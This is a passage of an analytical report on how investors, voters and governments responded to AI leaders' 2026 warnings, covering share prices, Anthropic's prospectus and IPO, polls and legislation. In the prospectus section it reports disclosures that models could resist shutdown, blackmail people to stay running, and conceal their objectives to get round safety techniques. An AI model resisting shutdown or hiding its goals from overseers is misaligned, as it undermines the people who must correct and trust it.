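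An abnormal return is meaningful only if it is large compared with a share's ordinary daily swings. If Nvidia often moves 2 points for no obvious reason, a fall of 2.4 points is unremarkable. A fall of about 5 points in a whole index of chipmakers is harder to explain by chance, because the random swings of individual companies partly cancel out. The method may also understate the effect, since Nvidia is so large that its own fall pulled down the market used for comparison.

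There were other reasons for chip shares to fall that day. The yield on ten-year American government bonds briefly passed 5% for the first time in nearly three years, and higher yields reduce what investors will pay now for profits far in the future. Oil came close to $110 a barrel after an attack on a Saudi pipeline. Investors also expected the Federal Reserve to raise interest rates two days later, and the previous Friday's inflation figure had been high, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks sink amid AI slowdown warnings* (2026).

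KC Rajkumar, an analyst at Lynx Equity Strategies, blamed bond yields and geopolitics instead of the essay. His check of the supply chain found no cancelled orders or slower deliveries of AI chips, according to the German report *KI-Aktien wie Micron, NVIDIA, AMD und Co. erholen sich*. He also noted that Amodei had not asked anyone to build less hardware. But customers had had only about a day to react, and a chipmaker's share price also depends on orders that may come years later.

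Bond yields also don't explain why some technology shares rose. *Wall Street's AI doomsday trade is here* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that Meta, Microsoft and Alphabet gained while Nvidia fell. The three that gained spend heavily on chips and could profit by spending less. Cybersecurity shares rose as well, according to Asianet Newsable's *S&P 500, Nasdaq, Dow Drop On Chipmaker Weakness, Treasury Yield Pressure*. This suggests that many investors were betting on slower spending and more demand for protection against hackers, rather than on extinction, which would ruin the buyers of chips as well as the sellers.

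OpenAI is not publicly traded, but shares in SoftBank, a Japanese company that is one of its main investors, fell 10.7% in Tokyo that Monday. Altman had both endorsed a slowdown and postponed OpenAI's listing over the weekend, so it is unclear from the fall which of the two worried shareholders more.

The warnings did not keep chip shares down for long. Nvidia traded at about $212 on 15 September and about $230 two weeks later, above its price before the essay. Shares in its competitor AMD rose from about $503 to $613 over the same fortnight, judging by the later prices in NDTV Profit's *Chips Signal Wall Street Recovery*. Other news moved both shares in that time, so the rise does not show that investors had dismissed the warnings.

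Investors may have decided that nobody would enforce a slowdown. Donald Trump played down the need for his administration to check AI's development. Giuseppe Sette of the investment-technology firm Reflexivity told Bloomberg that something big must have frightened the three leaders into agreeing, but that "with China in the race" he did not expect a major slowdown. If investors thought a binding limit would cut Nvidia's value by 30%, an abnormal fall of 2.4 points would mean that they had raised their estimate of the chance of a limit by 8 percentage points. The later recovery could mean that they had lowered it again.

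Later falls are even harder to connect with the warnings. In mid-October the main American indexes had their worst week since June. The Straits Times' *Nasdaq climbs as US chip and AI-linked stocks bounce back* (2026) linked the fall to interest rates and the cost of developing AI. On 24 November Nvidia fell 4.7% after Axios reported that many employees of Anthropic and OpenAI thought some unreleased models were becoming too powerful. But Business Standard's *US markets slide, Asian markets rebound as Nvidia rally fizzles out* also mentions planned American tariffs, and Nvidia's shares had just made their biggest gain since 2003, when Jensen Huang returned to lead the company.

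### The fall in software shares in February

Software shares fell sharply in early February 2026 after Anthropic released add-ons that let its Cowork agent do legal and other office work. On 3 February Thomson Reuters, which sells legal databases, lost about 16% of its value, and a Goldman Sachs basket of American software shares fell about 6%. Amodei's long essay on the dangers of AI had appeared eight days earlier, but press reports connected the falls with the add-ons.

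Investors were asking whether customers would still pay for software if an AI agent could do the same work. They could estimate the answer from sales and profit margins and act on it by selling one company's shares and buying another's. The rise in software shares on 14 September fits the same reasoning, because slower progress in AI would give those companies more time. On both occasions investors seem to have taken AI seriously as a competitor, which they could do whether or not they believed it would kill everyone.

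### What Anthropic told its shareholders

American law requires a company to disclose the main risks of buying its shares before it sells them to the public. Two days before Amodei's essay, Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* (2026) asked how Anthropic's lawyers would word a warning about the end of civilisation. The State of AI said that discussing existential risk had few consequences for Anthropic until its officers and directors had to sign a document about it.

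In its prospectus, published on 26 October, Anthropic warned that advanced AI systems could "pose catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", particularly if people misused or weaponised them or gave them a high degree of autonomy. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, reports that Anthropic acknowledged such concerns "within our organization". The company also told investors that models could resist being shut down or blackmail people to stay in operation, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*.

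Anthropic told investors in a legal document that its models had become better at getting round some safety techniques, for instance by concealing their objectives, and that its ability to measure their alignment "may decline as a result". This supports an essay by Jakub Pachocki, which described much the same problem with the models of OpenAI, a competitor.

In other passages of its prospectus, Anthropic described dangers to the public as dangers to its business. Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI* quotes its warning that a serious accident with any company's AI could bring a backlash and regulation that "could adversely affect our business". This sounds callous because a prospectus exists to tell shareholders how they might lose money.

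Anthropic's list of risks was unusually long, at 69,800 words compared with 15,600 in Meta's prospectus (Mills, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*). Jay Ritter, a share-listings expert at the University of Florida, told CBS News that companies commonly disclose a sprawling set of risks. David Hsu of the Wharton business school said Anthropic wanted investors to pay for increasingly autonomous AI while admitting that its abilities could outpace safety. He called this "not an ordinary technology risk".

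Risk disclosures also limit a company's legal liability. Under the Securities Act of 1933, people who buy newly issued shares can sue if the company omitted or misstated an important fact in its registration statement. If Anthropic had not mentioned catastrophic accidents and its shares collapsed after one, shareholders could claim that it had misled them. If it had warned them specifically, its lawyers could answer that the shareholders knew the danger when they bought.

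This protection does not cover lawsuits from people who were injured by an AI system and never bought shares. A company also takes a legal risk if it describes something as only a possibility after it has already happened, because courts have found such warnings misleading. Even so, lawyers usually have more to lose by omitting a risk than by including it.

### The Anthropic listing

Anthropic set its share price at $83 on 18 November, above the $70 to $78 it had projected earlier that month. It sold 980 million shares for $81.3bn, a record for an IPO, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). *Anthropic begins trading on Nasdaq in record-breaking IPO* (Revell, 2026) describes strong demand and reports that Anthropic set aside up to 20% of the shares for ordinary savers. The price valued the company at about $1.5tn, over 50% more than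 its June valuation.

Trading began the next day at $111.50 a share, which valued Anthropic at about $2tn. The shares closed at just over $97, 17% above the offer price, while American indexes were at seven-month lows, according to *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price* (Stan, 2026). The closing price valued the company at about $1.75tn. A first-day rise of this size is not unusual, because companies and their banks often set the offer price low to make sure the shares sell.

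Buyers of Anthropic's shares accepted unusual terms. The company told them on the first page of its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) that, as a public benefit corporation, it must balance their financial interests with those of the people its conduct affects and with its purpose of developing AI responsibly. The founders can also outvote them on most matters.

On the day of the listing, Amodei promised to take as long as necessary in training and releasing AI systems to be confident that they would stay under human control. "We will not bend to either business or political pressure," he wrote, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. But Anthropic had told investors in the prospectus that it would not slow down alone. Those who bought shares that morning probably gave the prospectus more weight than his promise, or expected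 the shares to do well even if he kept it.

The successful sale shows that a chief executive's talk of catastrophe, and even a written warning of it, did not keep investors away. It doesn't show that the warnings raised Anthropic's value, as some critics would expect them to. Anthropic's revenue was $33.2bn in the first nine months of 2026, up from $2.5bn in the same period of 2025, according to *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street* (Moran, 2026). Growth like that could have raised its value a lot even without the warnings. Gavin Ezekowitz, the chief investment officer of BFA Global Investors, told Moran that he and many other investors expected Anthropic to get "a large slice of the opportunity" in AI, which is an ordinary commercial reason to buy.

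### Why prices may ignore extinction

Share prices could stay high even if investors thought extinction quite likely, because no asset would pay anything afterwards. For example, a share might be worth $110 next year and a bond $105 if people survive. A 10% chance that everybody dies reduces the expected values to $99 and $94.50. The share is still worth about 4.8% more than the bond, so the danger gives investors no reason to sell shares and buy bonds.

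Mowshowitz makes the same point about Anthropic. Its bonds are rated just below investment grade, and its junior debt seems to yield around 8.5%. Lenders need compensation for the chance that Anthropic fails while the rest of the world carries on, but if its AI kills everyone, Mowshowitz observes, its bonds will be as worthless as its shares.

An investor who expects governments to restrict AI companies has good reason to sell his shares in them. One who fears extinction but thinks governments will do nothing may reasonably keep his Nvidia shares, since they will pay well as long as he survives. He could refuse to hold them on moral grounds, but one investor's refusal would hardly affect the price.

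### What interest rates can show

Someone who expects to die soon does have a financial reason to change his behaviour, because he has less reason to save. Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and Zachary Mazlish used this idea in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and real interest rates*. They looked at the real interest rate, which is the rate after subtracting inflation. In a standard model, leaving out uncertainty about growth, it is roughly:

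real interest rate = impatience + yearly risk of extinction + (*γ* × expected growth)

Here *γ* measures how much people prefer steady spending to spending that rises or falls. If impatience is 1% a year, growth is 2% and *γ* is 1, the real rate is 3%. A 1% yearly risk of extinction raises it to 4%, because lenders want compensation for the chance that they never enjoy the money. If AI instead raised growth to 10% a year, the rate would be 11%, because people who expect to be much richer would rather spend now than save. Long-term rates should therefore rise if investors expect AI to cause either rapid growth or extinction.

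Chow and his co-authors found that long-term real interest rates tended to be higher in countries where forecasters expected faster economic growth. In early 2023 they argued that these rates were too low for markets to be expecting transformative AI within about 30 years, whether it brought rapid growth or human extinction. The evidence for the argument about extinction is weaker, because no country has had a measured risk of extinction to compare with its interest rates.

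Markets could also be wrong, and a worried investor may not be able to correct them. He could borrow cheaply and spend the money, or bet that long-term bonds will fall in price. But the bet pays only if other investors start to share his fear in time for him to collect. Expectations about AI might even lower interest rates, for example if workers who feared losing their jobs saved more.

In *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (2025), Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi examined American bond yields around major AI model releases in 2023 and 2024. On average, long-term yields fell and stayed lower for weeks. In their model, such a fall means that investors expected slower growth than before, or thought extreme outcomes (extinction or extraordinary abundance) were less likely.

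The study measures changes in investors' expectations about AI, not how high those expectations were. If investors had expected an astonishing model and got a merely good one, yields could fall even though they still thought AI would transform the economy. The sample of releases is small, and other economic news can affect yields over several weeks. Companies often hint at a release in advance, so investors may react before the period the study covers.

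Bond yields barely moved after the September warnings. On 14 September the ten-year yield rose from 4.96% to 4.98%, and oil prices rose the same day. Under the model, real rates would have risen by about 1 percentage point if investors had gone from ignoring extinction to accepting a 10% risk of it over a decade, which Evan Hubinger considers a minimum. Expectations of slower growth may have held yields down, but such a small rise is no sign that investors suddenly came to share his fear.

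The ten-year yield had already risen about 1 percentage point from 3.97% in February. The model predicts a rise of that size for Hubinger's estimate, but Choe attributes higher yields to inflation, government debt and the war with Iran. Inflation-linked bonds would be a better guide because their yields leave out expected inflation, though government borrowing affects them too.

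## What the public and governments did

When Jacob Coxon, a junior employee, left Anthropic, his warnings drew 142 million views on X in about 36 hours, Axios reported. Dario Amodei and many others had been giving Axios similar warnings for years, but the tone and timing of Coxon's warnings "struck a nerve".

View counts don't show how many people read a post, because one user can see it several times or scroll past it. A poll by Reuters and Ipsos gives a better idea of how many people heard the warnings. Of 1,277 American adults questioned over four days ending on 20 September 2026, 69% said they had followed the news that major AI companies were calling for a slowdown, according to The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*. Fewer people seem to have heard about the attack on Hugging Face at first. Most participants in focus groups that the consultancy Engagious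 held in August did not know of it, according to its *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026).

In Prospect, Philip Ball criticised journalists for deferring to AI insiders. He blames a myth, which the technology companies have cultivated, that very clever men create machines nobody else can understand. That may explain the deference to Geoffrey Hinton, who has a Nobel prize. It explains less about why Coxon, who had far less standing than Amodei, caused a greater stir. Unlike Amodei, Coxon had just resigned over his warning.

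### What the polls asked

Polls about AI measure several opinions that are easy to confuse. Someone may want AI to slow down because it threatens their job but think the idea of extinction is nonsense, or may fear extinction and still distrust the executives who warn of it.

The most useful polls from before Coxon's resignation are Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel Wave 195* (2026) and a spring survey by YouGov (2026). Several others followed the September warnings. Public First conducted one for Politico, which The Blaze's *Poll* (2026) describes. The others include Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) and an AP-NORC poll in the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026). All of them cover the United States:

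| Poll | When and how many | Question | Main answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouGov | 31 March–2 April; 1,099 adult citizens | How concerned people are that AI "will cause the end of the human race on Earth" | 18% very, 27% somewhat |
| Pew | 22–28 June; 3,488 adults | How "the increased use of artificial intelligence (AI) in daily life makes you feel" | 52% more concerned than excited, 9% more excited, 37% equally both |
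| Public First | 13–15 September; 2,064 adults | How great the risk is that AI destroys humanity | 17% almost certain, 20% significant, 26% moderate |
| Reuters/Ipsos | Four days to 20 September; 1,277 adults | Whether slowing AI development would be good or bad | 55% good, 13% bad |
| Quinnipiac | Published 30 September | How much people trust the leaders of AI companies | 3% a lot, 21% some, 29% not so much, 45% not at all |
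| AP-NORC | Published by 8 October | Whether AI is developing too fast | 64% too fast, 27% about right, 8% too slow |

### General worry

General worry about AI rose long before September 2026. The share of Americans who told Pew Research Center that they were more concerned than excited about AI rose from 38% in December 2022 to 52% in August 2023. The rise coincided with the pause letter, Hinton's resignation and the statement on extinction, but also with the spread of ChatGPT, so the poll cannot show whether the warnings or ChatGPT caused it. The figure has since stayed between 50% and 52% through three more years of warnings.

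Pew's June poll came too early to show any effect of the September warnings, but Reuters and Ipsos asked one question both before and after them. The share of people who thought AI was having a negative impact on society rose from 36% in August to 39% in September, the highest since they first asked in March. The September poll has a margin of error of 3 points. If August's had the same margin, the margin on the change is about 4.2 points (3 × √2), so the rise could be due to chance.

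The Quinnipiac University Poll found even less movement. The share of Americans who expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives was 53% in September, barely changed from March. Both comparisons suggest that the warnings had at most a small immediate effect on people's general opinion of AI. The Hugging Face attack also became widely known during both periods, so even a large change would have been hard to attribute to the warnings alone.

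Some specific worries had grown earlier. In March 2026 the Quinnipiac University Poll found that 64% of people expected AI to do more harm than good in education, up from 54% in April 2025. The share who told Pew that AI would lead to fewer jobs over the next 20 years rose from 64% in August 2024 to 71% in June 2026.

### Fear of extinction

YouGov asked Americans about human extinction from AI several times before September. Its *the possibility that AI will cause the end of the human race* (2023) found 46% of 20,810 adults very or somewhat concerned in April 2023. YouGov got 43% when it repeated the question that November, and 45% in spring 2026. MarketingProfs' *How Concerned Are Americans About AI?* gives 36% for a survey of 1,110 adults in late 2024, so concern may have dipped and then recovered.

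National concern can hold steady while liberals and conservatives diverge. According to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, 42% of liberals and 45% of conservatives were concerned in 2023. By 2026, the share had risen to 61% among liberals but was almost unchanged among conservatives, at 44%. The change took place over three years, so the figures aren't evidence that Coxon or Amodei caused it.

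Quinnipiac found 73% of Americans very or somewhat concerned in September, compared with YouGov's 45% in the spring. The polls asked different questions, so the gap doesn't measure how many more people the warnings had frightened. Quinnipiac asked whether future AI systems "could potentially threaten human survival", which is easier to agree with than a question about AI ending the human race. YouGov's respondents could also choose "not sure", and 18% did, while almost everyone gave Quinnipiac a definite answer. Counting only definite answers, the figures are about 74% for Quinnipiac and 55% for YouGov, which reduces the gap from 28 points to about 20. Different wording could explain the rest, or some of it could be a real increase.

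"Concerned" is also ambiguous. People can think extinction unlikely and still be very concerned about it, because it would be so terrible. On 10 September, YouGov's *the possibility of artificial intelligence (AI) ending all human life* (2026) asked people in Britain whether this was "a realistic or unrealistic prospect", which comes closer to measuring belief.

Public First also asked people what they believed, and about one American in six said AI would almost certainly destroy humanity. That is far more drastic than Evan Hubinger's estimate of a more than 10% chance, which alarmed many people. IRTAFAX's *Розвиток ШІ хочуть пригальмувати*, a Ukrainian report of the poll, gives the average across six countries as 12%. These results are hard to take literally, because many respondents were probably expressing general alarm instead of estimating a probability.

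People also worry more about humans misusing AI than about AI acting on its own. Quinnipiac found that 52% were more concerned about humans using AI to do harm, and 33% about autonomous agents. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reported a poll of 2,051 adults on 16–18 September in which most respondents worried that AI would act on its own to harm people, but even more worried that people would misuse it. The public therefore took the leaders' warnings about loss of control seriously, though it was more worried about misuse.

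### Support for slowing down

Support for slowing AI depends heavily on the choices a pollster offers. When Public First asked Americans to choose between pausing and continuing the development of more powerful AI, 48% chose a pause and 31% chose to continue. Quinnipiac offered four options, and 30% chose to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, while 47% chose to slow down. Some who wanted a pause in the first poll would probably have accepted a slowdown if Public First had offered one. CBS News found that very few people wanted to stop AI completely.

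None of these polls repeats a question about slowing down AI that was asked before September, so they can't show whether the warnings increased support for it. But many people wanted restraints before Amodei asked for them. In spring 2026, 75% of Americans told YouGov that AI should be more regulated, including 48% who wanted much more regulation. The September warnings may have given this majority another argument for regulation they already supported.

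CBS News reported that most Americans thought the United States must develop AI faster than China. But when Reuters and Ipsos made people choose, 73% said it was more important to develop AI safely, and only 23% said it was more important to stay ahead of other countries. These results are consistent, because people can want both and still put safety first when they have to choose. In Engagious' focus groups, some conservative men worried that American rules would not bind China. Most of these men supported a binding international agreement, as Amodei does.

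### Trust in the people giving the warnings

Quinnipiac found that 74% of Americans had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. It gave no earlier figure, so this distrust may have existed well before September.

Distrust is also different from thinking that the warnings are insincere, and none of the questions above was about sincerity. Someone may distrust Sam Altman because she thinks he exaggerates the danger, or because she thinks he believes in it and keeps building AI anyway. Evan Greer of the digital-rights group Fight for the Future, for example, says in Truthout's *Describing Himself as a “Hoax Buster,” Trump Dismisses Legitimate AI Concerns* that "we can't really trust anything these self-interested billionaires say", but that people should believe them about the danger of what they are building.

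A pollster could ask half of a sample whether chief executives who warn about AI mostly believe what they say or mostly want to help their companies, and ask the other half the same question about employees who have resigned. The difference between the two sets of answers would show how much a resignation adds to a speaker's credibility.

### What warnings do to an audience

In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi of the University of Zurich tested whether talk of extinction distracts people from the harm AI does now. In three survey experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain, they randomly assigned participants to read headlines about AI's catastrophic risks, its immediate harms or its benefits, then asked about their concerns. Headlines about catastrophe made people more worried about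 catastrophe but no less worried about immediate harms. Overall, participants were much more concerned about immediate harms than about catastrophe.

Hoes and Gilardi assigned the headlines at random, so their experiments are much better evidence about cause and effect than the polls. The experiments weaken the claim that fear of extinction makes people worry less about other dangers. But reading a few headlines is different from living through weeks of coverage, and the experiments do not show how warnings affect the time legislators spend on each danger.

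Older research on persuasion suggests that listeners are more likely to believe a speaker who argues against his own interest. Elaine Walster, Elliot Aronson and Darcy Abrahams tested this in *On increasing the persuasiveness of a low prestige communicator* (1966) by having participants read remarks by a criminal or a prosecutor about how much power the courts should have. The criminal persuaded hardly anyone when he argued for weaker courts, but he was about as persuasive as the prosecutor when he argued for stronger ones. Alice Eagly, Wendy Wood and Shelly Chaiken found in 1978 that a speaker also seems less biased, and persuades more people, when he says something his audience does not expect from someone in his position.

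An executive who says his product might kill everyone should be very persuasive if listeners think the warning hurts him, but many evidently don't think it does. Axios observed that when companies warn of catastrophe while spending hundreds of billions of dollars to speed AI up, critics hear "either hypocrisy or fear-based marketing". Critics have less reason to suspect marketing when the warning comes from a departing researcher, which may partly explain why Coxon's spread further.

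Some people distrust AI leaders' calls for regulation even when the rules would clearly hurt the leaders' own companies. Donald Trump asked why AI companies wanted regulation that "will drive them into oblivion and bankruptcy", and accused Amodei of pretending to be a "perfect little angel", according to Gulf News' *‘I am the hoax buster’: Trump rejects AI danger warnings*. He treated the harm to the companies as a reason for suspicion. People who already think a speaker is scheming can assume that an apparent sacrifice has a hidden benefit.

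Engagious compared executives' warnings with an actual incident. It played scripts about AI risk to groups of conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women, who registered their reactions as they listened. In July, listeners heard that they should worry about catastrophe because Elon Musk, Altman and Amodei did. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. In August, Engagious replaced the warnings with the story of the Hugging Face attack and reported a "sizable persuasive effect".

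This was not a controlled experiment. Engagious also changed other parts of the script, which now admitted that the danger sounded like science fiction, and Engagious was looking for a message that would build support for regulation. It gives no numbers for the effect. Still, an event could plausibly persuade people who distrust the speakers, because they do not have to judge anyone's motives. Participants in the first round supported the six proposed rules whether or not they feared a future catastrophe, so winning support for safety laws may not require a warning of extinction.

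### The backlash argument

Some critics think the companies' leaders have brought public hostility on themselves. Capital Brief's *AI leaders can't sell doom and expect applause* argues that founders told people AI could replace them "or worse", and now seem baffled that people believed it. It notes that Altman described the bad case in 2023 as "lights out for all of us", and that nobody forced the executives to sign that year's statement on extinction.

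Axios notes that many people are unimpressed by their own experience of today's AI when companies say it will transform their lives, and people who hear that future AI will be vastly more powerful ask why the companies are racing to build it.

The evidence that warnings caused the backlash is weaker. Axios reported that until September the hostility centred mostly on lost jobs, deepfakes, power bills and data centres. In the AP-NORC report, Ron Theusch, a truck driver in Minnesota, mentioned "Terminator" when he described people's fears, but said his own main concern was losing his job to self-driving trucks. People can notice a data centre or a rising power bill without a chief executive pointing it out. Executives warned about both job losses and extinction, and the warnings about jobs may have added more to the hostility.

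The significance of a backlash also depends on the leaders' motives. If they were using fear to sell their products, hostility from customers would show that the plan was failing. Leaders who sincerely wanted limits on AI might accept some unpopularity, because angry voters could help bring those limits about.

Public opinion may matter little to politicians until an event makes an issue urgent. In a discussion at The Argument, a political magazine that had polled voters about AI, its data director, Lakshya Jain, compared AI with abortion. Polls had shown that overturning *Roe v. Wade*, the ruling that protected abortion rights in America, was unpopular, but they did not show how badly it would hurt Republicans in 2022 until it happened. His colleague Kobe Yank-Jacobs worried that voters would not give AI similar priority without a crisis.

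### The White House

On 14 September, two days after Amodei called for the industry to slow down, Trump posted about AI six times on social media. He called the idea that AI would destroy the world a "hoax", compared it with warnings about climate change, and said the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. He also said America must not lose the AI race with China.

The next day, Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House of Representatives, offered a milder interpretation, saying Trump meant that "you're not all going to be dead in 10 years", Truthout reported. Even Hubinger could agree that this is the most likely outcome. Johnson was rejecting a prediction of certain death, which is easier to dismiss than a warning about a serious risk.

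But Trump's administration did make some response to the warnings. Johnson had already suggested that Trump and the executives should "go in a big room, close the door and sort this out", according to Salon's *“Hoax”: Trump dismisses AI concerns among bipartisan calls for regulation* (2026). On 29 September Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with six companies: Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) reported that it covered internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. Trump called it "morally binding", but it is voluntary and no court can enforce it.

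Common Dreams points out that Trump uses "super intelligence" as another name for artificial intelligence in general, so the term in the accord's title does not necessarily mean AI far beyond human ability.

The accord could make companies more careful, but auditors and board committees do not by themselves slow development. Meta and Nvidia signed it even though their heads, Mark Zuckerberg and Jensen Huang, had rejected a slowdown earlier that month. This suggests that the accord required little they opposed.

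The warnings probably help to explain why the accord came in September, since the executives' statements and the talk of a meeting came first. They do not explain why it was voluntary, but that fitted Trump's existing policy. He had already signed executive orders to limit state regulation, and TVW reports that he opted for a voluntary partnership in which intelligence agencies examine frontier models before release. The accord did not immediately win over the public, as 67% of Americans disapproved of his handling of AI in the AP-NORC poll.

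### Congress

Members of Congress reacted to Coxon's resignation within a day or so, though many had already been worried about AI. The Democratic senator Chris Murphy accused the companies of a "blind race to build a death machine first". Ted Lieu, a Democratic congressman, renewed his push for a law requiring an AI "kill switch". Bernie Sanders, an independent senator from Vermont, arranged a briefing for senators on AI's dangers.

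Most of these reactions are weak evidence that the warnings changed anyone's mind. Lieu was renewing an existing proposal. Axios noted that Sanders had already proposed a ban on superintelligence and a moratorium on data centres, and that the Hugging Face attack had alarmed people in Washington before Coxon resigned. Ted Cruz's reaction is more informative because he is a Republican senator and one of the strongest advocates of beating China. He departed from his usual emphasis by calling the risks "dangerous and frightening" and saying that AI needed guardrails, although he could still vote against any particular rule.

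Sanders and the Democratic congressman Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September. According to Common Dreams, it would:

- prohibit companies from developing or deploying superintelligent systems;
- pause advanced AI development until federal safety rules were in place;
- create a cabinet-level agency to oversee AI.

Sanders's bill goes much further than Amodei's and Altman's own proposals, neither of which includes a general pause. The leaders' warnings gave him an argument for stopping work that they want to continue.

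Restrictions had some support on both the left and the right. Sanders appeared at an event for human-controlled AI with Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Trump. Salon reported that Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief lobbyist, met members of both parties to discuss their anxieties about AI. But Congress had little time to act before the elections of 3 November, because the House was in recess until that month.

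Alexandr Wang's warning on 22 November prompted more calls for action. Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic congresswoman from Arizona, asked how many more engineers and scientists at the leading companies would have to warn Congress before it regulated those companies. She wanted Congress to pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence, and said it could not wait until 2027. Sanders asked the new Democratic majority to do the same. Congress had still not passed the ban more than two months after Coxon resigned.

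California enacted SB 53, the main American law on catastrophic risks from AI, in 2025, before the warnings of autumn 2026. The warnings may have made later laws more likely, but up to late November their clearest effects in Washington were speeches, meetings and the voluntary accord.

### Britain and other governments

The British government's *Artificial intelligence update* of 7 September, the day before Coxon resigned, listed no bill on frontier AI. A week later Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights called for a comprehensive AI law and a single regulator, in *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks*. The committee was probably not responding to that week's warnings, because parliamentary committees usually gather evidence for months before they report. King Charles III, who has no power to regulate AI companies, planned to host them at a gathering in Scotland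 as the worries grew, Gulf News reported.

The public gave the British government some reason to act. YouGov published *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* after the September warnings, though worry could have been rising before them. In Public First's six-country poll, between 45% and 51% of people in each country, including Britain, supported a pause in developing more powerful AI. Protesters held a March Against AI Extinction in London on 21 November.

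European Commission President Ursula von der Leyen supported a more cautious approach to the most powerful models. IRTAFAX reports that she announced discussions with leading AI companies and international cooperation on testing, early warning and safety. These plans resemble parts of what Amodei asked for, but that does not show that he prompted them, because governments had been cooperating on AI testing for years.

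On 13 September, China's minister of state security, Chen Yixin, warned that AI endangered China's national security. He singled out Anthropic's Claude Mythos and an OpenAI model for their hacking abilities. He feared that foreign powers would use such technology to threaten social order, whereas Amodei and Altman were warning that its makers might lose control of it.
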